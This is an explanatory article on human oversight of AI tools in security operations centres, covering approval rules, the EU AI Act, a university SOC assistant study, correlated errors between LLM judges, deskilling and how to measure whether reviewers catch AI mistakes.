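A defensive action that needs prior approval can't protect anyone while the only person who can approve it is asleep. In September 2026, attackers using an AI agent broke into the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a largely volunteer organisation that finds and reports software flaws. DIVD said the attackers gained full control of its ticketing server "in seconds", according to Help Net Security's *AI agent used Zammad zero-days to breach Dutch vulnerability disclosure non-profit* (2026).

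According to the iXBT article, DIVD took 19 minutes to detect the intrusion, 19 hours to prepare a first response and another 9 hours to contain the attack. Published timings for the incident conflict, but if these are roughly right, a faster detection tool would have saved DIVD at most 19 minutes, while an approver on call could have saved many hours.

*Скорость автоматизированных атак растёт* reports a proposal to measure the time spent on detection, investigation, decision, containment and recovery separately. A SOC that does this may find that it needs a better duty roster more than an autonomous agent. In *Two Zero-Days Exploited in Attack on Dutch Institute for Vulnerability* (Muncaster, 2026), the head of an IT services company advises deciding in advance who may order containment.

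Each rule that requires approval should also specify what happens if nobody replies. For a production server, the system might call a second approver after five minutes. After ten minutes, it might block the server's connections to unfamiliar addresses while leaving customers connected. That step could still cause some disruption, so the team should test it beforehand.

No approval process can keep up with the fastest attacks, and even a three-minute AI investigation is too slow against an attacker who moves in 27 seconds. DIVD said network segmentation, which restricts traffic between sections of a network, helped limit the damage. In Unit 42's case, rules protecting the company's code prevented the attacker from planting backdoors in its cloud configuration. Controls like these work before anyone has to make a decision, and they are a reasonable priority because many AI-assisted attacks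 still succeed through basic security gaps, according to PYMNTS's *AI Cyberattacks Leave Businesses Less Time to Respond*.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Practitioners in the EU disagree about what the law permits. In the interviews by Thurner and colleagues, one analyst believed there were no regulations "at all", while an engineer considered regulations "showstoppers", especially for automation.

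For AI systems it classes as high-risk, the EU AI Act requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively (Article 14). Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

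The EU has postponed these duties. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as critical infrastructure and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery.

Most SOC tools probably aren't high-risk. Annex III includes AI that serves as a safety component in critical infrastructure, but under Recital 55, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify as safety components. This probably excludes a tool used only for a power company's cybersecurity. Recitals help courts interpret a law and have less force than articles, but this one addresses the question directly.

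Because of the word "solely", the exclusion might not apply to a system that detects intrusions and also controls the pressure in a water pipe. Annex III separately covers AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour, so a tool that scores employees as possible insider threats needs its own legal assessment, even if it has "security" in its name.

Article 14 is still a useful checklist for a SOC that doesn't have to follow it. During an exercise, the team can ask the night shift to stop the automated system and reverse its last action. If the night shift can't find the control or lacks permission to use it, the company has no effective supervision of the system.

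### Guidance from NIST and CISA

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a preliminary draft of its *Cyber AI Profile* in December 2025. The profile applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to AI in three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. It is voluntary and can help a company find gaps in its policies, but the company still has to decide which actions need approval.

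Guidance for factories, power stations and water systems is more cautious. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), Australia's cyber security centre and partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment. In this guidance, which is also not binding, the agencies advise keeping people involved in decisions, giving AI systems safe ways to fail and not using LLMs to make safety decisions.

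Isolating an infected office laptop interrupts one person's work, but isolating a control computer could leave operators unable to see the temperature of a boiler. This is why the plant operator makes the decision in the last row of the approval table, even if the SOC is certain that the computer is infected. The SOC and the operator should agree beforehand on what they can safely disconnect, because they won't have time to work it out during an attack.

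### Who answers for a mistake

A security chief interviewed by Thurner and colleagues imagined telling a customer that ransomware had encrypted its files because an LLM made a mistake. The chief said the customer wouldn't care about the technology and would want accountability.

Article 20 of the EU's NIS2 Directive requires the management bodies of companies in important sectors to approve the company's cybersecurity measures and oversee their implementation. These bodies can be held liable if the company breaches its security duties, and they keep these responsibilities when the company buys an autonomous tool.

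Each row of the approval table should have a named owner within the company who accepts the risk of its automatic actions. For the production server, that should be someone responsible for the business service, because the SOC doesn't bear the consequences of an outage. One analyst in the interviews described a rule requiring at least two people to approve a playbook before its release. That rule suits automatic actions well, since approving one playbook may authorise hundreds of later decisions.

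It would be unfair to blame the analyst on duty for an action that ran under an approved rule before they could stop it. It would be just as unfair to blame an analyst who had 20 seconds to approve an action from a one-line summary. An approval request should show the original evidence, what the action would interrupt and how to undo it.

A company that pays an outside provider to run its SOC should put the approval table in the contract, because the provider sees the alert first but may not know that an affected server handles payroll. The contract should specify who may isolate the server overnight and who pays if isolating it was a mistake.

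## Organising a review that finds mistakes

An approval rule works only if the person approving an action would notice if the action were wrong. That depends on how many requests they receive, what information each one includes, and what happens to people who refuse.

### What an approver can check in two minutes

Suppose an AI system sends one analyst 240 requests for approval in an eight-hour shift. Even without breaks, the analyst has an average of two minutes for each. Requests also come in bursts, and if 90 arrive in one hour, the analyst has 40 seconds for each.

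In two minutes, an analyst can read "Isolate FIN-LT-22: malicious PowerShell, 94% confidence" and the explanation below it, but can't also open the original event, confirm which laptop had that network address at the time and find out whether its user is in the middle of a payment run. If those checks take six minutes, one analyst can handle 80 requests in an eight-hour shift, so 240 requests need three analysts.

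A team with only one analyst has to cut the number of approval requests, which can improve oversight. If it lets 180 easily reversed actions, such as ending a user's sessions, run under supervision without prior approval, the analyst has eight minutes for each of the other 60.

A reviewer also needs the original evidence, enough competence to know what normal activity looks like, and the authority to refuse a recommendation without finding a manager first. Refusing must not carry a penalty either. In many workflows, approving takes one click while refusing opens a form, and the extra time counts against analysts whose manager ranks them by tickets closed per hour. If an analyst refuses and the threat turns out to be real, the record shows one person overruling a system that was right. In a fairer design, reviewers give a one-line reason whether they approve or refuse, and managers treat a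 reasoned refusal that proves wrong as an ordinary mistake.

### Four styles of explanation

Many products attach an explanation to each recommendation to help the reviewer judge it. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four styles of explanation. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each style.

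The confidence display was a bar showing how likely the AI's answer was to be right. The written rationale was two or three sentences of reasoning. The counterfactual showed what would change the recommendation. For example, the alert would have a lower priority if its source address weren't on a list of known threats. The hybrid showed the confidence bar and let the participant open a rationale.

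| Explanation | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Reported workload (0–100) | Changed first judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 | 12% |
| Written rationale | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 | 18% |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 | 19% |
| Hybrid | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 | 23% |

Participants decided fastest with the written rationale, but Rajhans reports that novices sometimes accepted it uncritically. Participants made more correct decisions with the counterfactual and the hybrid, and the difference between those two could be due to chance. Rajhans still recommends the written rationale as the default for junior analysts, although the results suggest giving them something they have to test.

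The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show that any of the four is better than none. Rajhans also didn't report separate results for the cases in which the AI was wrong. The study's "trust calibration" score came from a questionnaire about how much participants trusted the system, so a high score can just as well mean misplaced trust. Rajhans works for the security vendor Palo Alto Networks and describes the design advice as preliminary.

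*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) summarises studies outside security in which explanations made people rely too much on AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easier than solving the problem alone. A reviewer needs only seconds to check the event record showing that Word started the PowerShell command, but a paragraph arguing that the command resembles a software update is hard to check.

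### An assistant that shows its evidence

Researchers at the University of South Florida built an AI assistant, the SOC AI Companion, while two of them worked as front-line analysts in a university SOC. For a typical alert, the assistant looks up the outside address in threat databases, searches the SIEM for the internal machine that contacted that address, identifies the machine's owner and drafts a report. It can read the SOC's systems but not change them, and runs on local models so sensitive data stays inside the university.

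In *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou used eight real tickets to test a prototype assistant they had built themselves. They handled each ticket once by hand and once with the assistant. They report a time saving of about 40%, though their published times add up to 36%. The assisted attempt was 56% faster when the researcher had already done the ticket by hand, but only 4% faster when the assisted attempt came first.

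One of their tickets has an example of a good correction. The alert warned of SQL injection, an attempt to insert database commands into a web request. The assistant called it malicious because the detection rule had fired and a threat database had flagged the sender. The analyst told it to look at the traffic itself, which was a request for an image with "Reverse(1)" in its file name. The assistant then changed its verdict to a likely false positive.

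Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) report in *It is Not Yet Another Tool* that they opened the Companion to other analysts for the last four months of a 14-month study. The SOC's managers chose only experienced analysts, because experienced analysts were less likely to miss errors. Six analysts used it on 108 tickets, and three of the six handled 100 of those.

At first the Companion reported its lookups as text. The text was accurate, but the analysts didn't trust it, and one insisted on repeating every lookup by hand. They used the tool on three tickets in more than four weeks. The researchers then made the software attach a screenshot of each page it consulted. The language model could write a false sentence about a lookup, but it could not produce the image. Analysts used the tool much more after that, and over the last four weeks they used it for 48% of the SOC's tickets. The screenshots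 probably explain much of the increase, though the researchers also changed the report layout, and analysts began writing their own instructions for the tool.

A screenshot proves what a page showed but not that the page was relevant. One alert included the hash of a malware sample as background on why the rule existed. The Companion looked up the hash and wrote its report as though the malware were on the university's machine, an error that a genuine screenshot of the lookup would not have revealed.

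### What the analysts corrected

The analysts used at least some of the Companion's text in 98 of the 108 closing reports (91%), but kept its verdict on only 72 tickets (67%) and its recommended action on 74 (69%). The breakdown of verdicts below combines the study's published counts.

| Companion's verdict | Tickets | Analyst agreed | Analyst chose a less serious verdict | Analyst chose a more serious verdict |
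|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 30 | 22 | 8 | – |
| Uncertain | 40 | 12 | 26 | 2 |
| Benign | 38 | 38 | – | 0 |

Many corrections drew on local knowledge. Of the 26 uncertain cases that analysts closed as benign, 15 involved the same alert about a tunnelling service. Students at a university commonly run this service on their own devices, but the Companion had no way to look that up. On another 12 tickets, the analyst identified a device or user, or supplied other evidence, after the Companion's searches found nothing.

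The Companion once named a suspicious domain that appeared neither in the alert nor in any search result. The analyst discovered that it was invented by asking where it had come from. *Towards AI-Driven Human-Machine Co-Teaming for Adaptive and Agile Cyber Security Operation Centers* (Albanese, Ou and colleagues, 2026) reports that this happened more often in a related prototype with a small model. The prototype found relevant intelligence for eight of ten tickets. In the other two, it invented indicators or made irrelevant connections, then looked up the invented items as if they were real. The researchers could see this because the system recorded every lookup.

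The table shows that the analysts changed 36 verdicts, making 34 of them less serious, but left all 38 "benign" verdicts as they were. Banstola, Irving and colleagues take the corrections as a sign that the analysts didn't trust the tool too much, but the pattern suggests they may have accepted "benign" too readily. Those 38 verdicts may all have been right, since most alerts are harmless, but nobody investigated them independently. In Microsoft's phishing trial, false "safe" verdicts did the most damage. The analysts also deleted the Companion's stated doubts from 26 reports, so later readers wouldn't know about them.

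The three main users closed their tickets in a median of 9.9, 7.6 and 20.6 minutes. The researchers estimate a time saving of 30–50%, but they could compare these times only with the analysts' own guesses about manual work. The third analyst had guessed 8 minutes for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one, so a saving is hard to confirm. Analysts also chose which tickets to give the tool, and may have picked the ones it handled well.

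### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

If reviewers judge a case before seeing the AI's verdict, a false "safe" verdict can't sway that first judgement. Liu and Gao summarise research that found deciding first reduces over-reliance on AI. Microsoft's trial suggests the benefit could be large, because analysts missed far more phishing emails after seeing a false "safe" verdict than when they saw no verdict. But the trial didn't test deciding first, and an analyst may still abandon a correct answer after seeing the AI's. The software should therefore store both the first and final judgements.

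The drawback is time. Suppose an analyst needs ten minutes to judge an alert alone, three minutes to review the AI's answer, and one minute to compare the two:

| Arrangement for 100 alerts | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Review the AI's answer every time | 300 |
| Decide first on ten alerts, review the rest | 380 |
| Decide first every time | 1,100 |

Judging every alert before seeing the AI's answer takes longer than working without AI. Doing this for one alert in ten takes 80 minutes. The team can pick some of those alerts at random and others because wrongly closing them would be serious.

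A faster version lets the AI collect the logs and hides only its verdict and recommendation. In the Companion study, analysts handling tickets manually spent most of their time copying information between systems and little on judgement, so this version keeps most of the time saving. However, the analyst still depends on the AI's choice of logs. If the AI searched only the past 24 hours, the analyst's first judgement will also miss anything earlier.

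### Adding a second person

A second reviewer helps most when that person works independently. The rates from Microsoft's trial can illustrate the difference. An analyst who saw a false "safe" verdict missed the phishing email 46% of the time, and one who saw no verdict missed it 17% of the time. If their mistakes are independent:

- Two reviewers who both see the verdict miss 0.46 × 0.46 = 21%.
- One who sees it and one who doesn't miss 0.46 × 0.17 = 8%.

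Both results are optimistic because an email that fools one person is more likely to fool another. A second reviewer who knows what a colleague decided may also check less carefully, and each of two approvers can assume the other opened the log.

Giving the two people different questions avoids some of this. Before the team isolates a production server, an analyst can check whether the threat is real while someone from the business checks what the isolation would interrupt. A second check takes up another person's time, so it makes sense to reserve it for actions that are hard to reverse and for closing alerts on administrator accounts.

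### Why two agreeing models are weaker evidence than they seem

A second model is much cheaper than a second person, and some teams will be tempted to treat agreement between two models as confirmation. The trouble is that models tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this in ten LLMs acting as judges. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.21, on a scale where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. The standard formula for the number of independent judges that n correlated ones are worth is:

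n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation) = 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

This matches the researchers' own figure of roughly 3.5.

For two models, suppose each misses 10% of attacks. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same attack 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.21, the figure is:

0.1² + 0.21 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 2.9%

A team that assumes the models' errors are independent would underestimate the risk almost threefold. If the correlation were 0.5, both models would miss 5.5% of attacks, and the second model would catch fewer than half of the attacks the first one missed.

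Two good models can still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more strongly correlated between accurate models, and between models with the same developer or architecture. Even a different kind of AI system may not help much, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) describes two kinds of automated judge that made mistakes in the same places. The correlation in alert triage could be higher or lower than in these tests. Hossain and colleagues recommend estimating it from a small set of trusted examples, and a SOC that plants test attacks already has some.

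### A second model that reads the first one's conclusion

A checking model has a further weakness if it can see another system's conclusions. Liu and Gao asked LLMs to find security flaws in C and C++ functions and gave them notes from a program-analysis tool, some of which were deliberately false. False assurances claimed that a missing safety check existed, and false alarms claimed that an existing check was missing. The models could disprove either kind by reading the code.

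False assurances reduced the share of vulnerable functions that the model deepseek-chat recognised from 75%, with true notes, to 64%. Four of the seven models tested later showed significant drops of 13 to 19 points. False alarms didn't significantly lower accuracy in any of the 11 model configurations, and they sometimes raised it, because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

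The models could often have caught the false assurances. In its ordinary answers, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When the researchers had it verify each claim in a separate request, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. Liu and Gao argue that an alarm gives the model something to look for, while an assurance gives it a reason to stop looking. That would also fit how the analysts behaved in Microsoft's trial.

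Rewording the notes as claims to be verified raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances from 64% to 82% on the first set of functions. On a new set, accuracy rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be chance. Verifying the claims in a separate request and showing the model which ones had failed produced a larger gain, from 54% to 66%, on functions the researchers hadn't used before. For a second model, qwen-plus, the gain was half as large and not statistically significant.

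The verification step also rejected 45% of the tool's true warnings, so in a SOC it looks more suitable for challenging the reasons to close an alert than for deciding which warnings to ignore. If the first model closes the finance laptop's alert because "IT had scheduled a software rollout", a second model can search the change calendar for that rollout without seeing the verdict. Ordinary software can do the same check if the claim includes a ticket number. Liu and Gao used fabricated notes and functions taken out of their surrounding programs, so the size of the effect in alert triage is unknown.

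### Loss of skill

All these arrangements still need people who can judge a case without the AI. Junior analysts have the most to gain from an assistant because they know the least, which also makes them the least able to check it. The managers in the Companion study therefore kept newer analysts away from the tool. That can't be a permanent solution, because analysts become experienced by working through routine cases, which are the cases SOCs most want to automate.

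For *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations*, Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues (2026) spent six months developing AI tools with analysts in a multinational company's SOC. The analysts generally checked the output before relying on it. But one new recruit reported starting investigations with the tool and recommended it for training other newcomers. The study didn't measure whether this helped the recruit learn faster or kept them from learning to start an investigation alone. Even an experienced Companion user said, towards the end of the Companion trial, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

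The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced an AI detection system with those done without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a bowel growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648.

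The fall is large enough to matter, but the study didn't assign doctors or patients at random. The later patients may have been healthier, or something else may have changed between the two periods. The study covers one country and a few months, and spotting growths on a video differs from investigating an alert. All the doctors were experienced, so the study can't show how AI affects beginners.

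Results from other colonoscopy studies are mixed. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report better later results for doctors who had trained with AI, but they studied only six. In a Danish trial, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, AI significantly improved detection by experts but not by less experienced doctors, the reverse of what is usually expected. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a more recent trial report, still calls the evidence scarce. Loss of skill is a plausible risk for a SOC, which can measure it in its own staff.

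Regular practice without AI trains analysts and lets the team measure their skill. Each analyst could work five old cases a week with the AI switched off, choosing a verdict and naming the cause of the alert. At ten minutes a case, that takes 50 minutes, or about 2% of a 40-hour week. The cases need verified answers, and the team can compare each quarter's scores with the last. New analysts could handle each common type of alert by hand before they use the AI for it. If their unaided scores stop improving once they start using the AI, they need more practice without it.

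Rotation spreads the practice across ordinary work. An analyst might spend three weeks on AI-assisted triage and the fourth on threat hunting, or on reviewing closed alerts without seeing the verdicts. Rotation also means several people can keep the SOC running when the AI is unavailable. It makes the team somewhat less efficient, because people are slower at work they do less often.

### Why a 98% approval rate means little

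Managers often have one figure for human review, which is how often people approve what the AI recommends. Suppose three teams each receive 1,000 recommendations and approve 980 of them:

| Team | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones rejected | Correct ones rejected | Wrong ones approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 100 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| C | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

Teams A, B and C each approved 98% of the recommendations they reviewed. Team A caught every mistake. Team B let 80 mistakes through, and Team C rejected only good advice, so it would have done better to approve everything. A manager can't tell the teams apart without knowing which recommendations were wrong.

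The most direct test of whether reviewers catch mistakes is to plant wrong advice and count how often they accept it. For example, the assistant might recommend isolating a machine that appears nowhere in the alert, or dismiss a staged attack as a software update. If reviewers accept 18 of 40 planted items, the acceptance rate is 45%, and the true rate is probably between 31% and 60%. The team should report false all-clears separately from false alarms, because reviewers may be good at catching one and poor at catching the other.

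Advice planted to test analysts must never take effect, so the system has to intercept the action after approval, and someone on duty has to know which items are tests. Staff should know that tests happen, and managers should use individual results to guide training, not to set pay. Otherwise analysts will concentrate on spotting tests, or refuse anything slightly unusual.

Teams need to measure how often overrides are correct, as well as the override rate, the share of recommendations that people reject or change. In the Companion study, analysts removed the recommended action from 31% of tickets, but nobody established how often they were right. A team can have someone investigate a sample of overridden cases without seeing the AI's recommendation or the analyst's decision. If most of the overrides were correct, the AI needs fixing, but if most were wrong, the reviewers may lack information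 or training.

Short review times can reveal approvals that nobody could have checked, such as a median of six seconds for a decision that requires opening a log. Long times are harder to interpret because they can include interruptions and ends of shifts, as they did in the Companion study, where times ranged from 2.2 minutes to about five days. Recording whether the reviewer opened the original evidence also helps, although a reviewer can open a log without reading it.

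Errors found later include attacks missed in closed alerts, outages caused by approved actions, and mistakes corrected in finished reports. The team should be able to trace each one to the original decision and see what the reviewer had on screen and how many other requests were waiting. The number of errors found depends on how hard the team looks, so it may rise after the team starts sampling closed alerts, even if the reviews haven't got worse.

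The team can also use these measures to test changes to the review. If analysts accept 45% of planted errors at 240 approvals a shift, the team can cut the load to 60 and repeat the test with new items. If the rate hardly moves, lack of time wasn't the main problem, and the next thing to change is the evidence on the approval screen.
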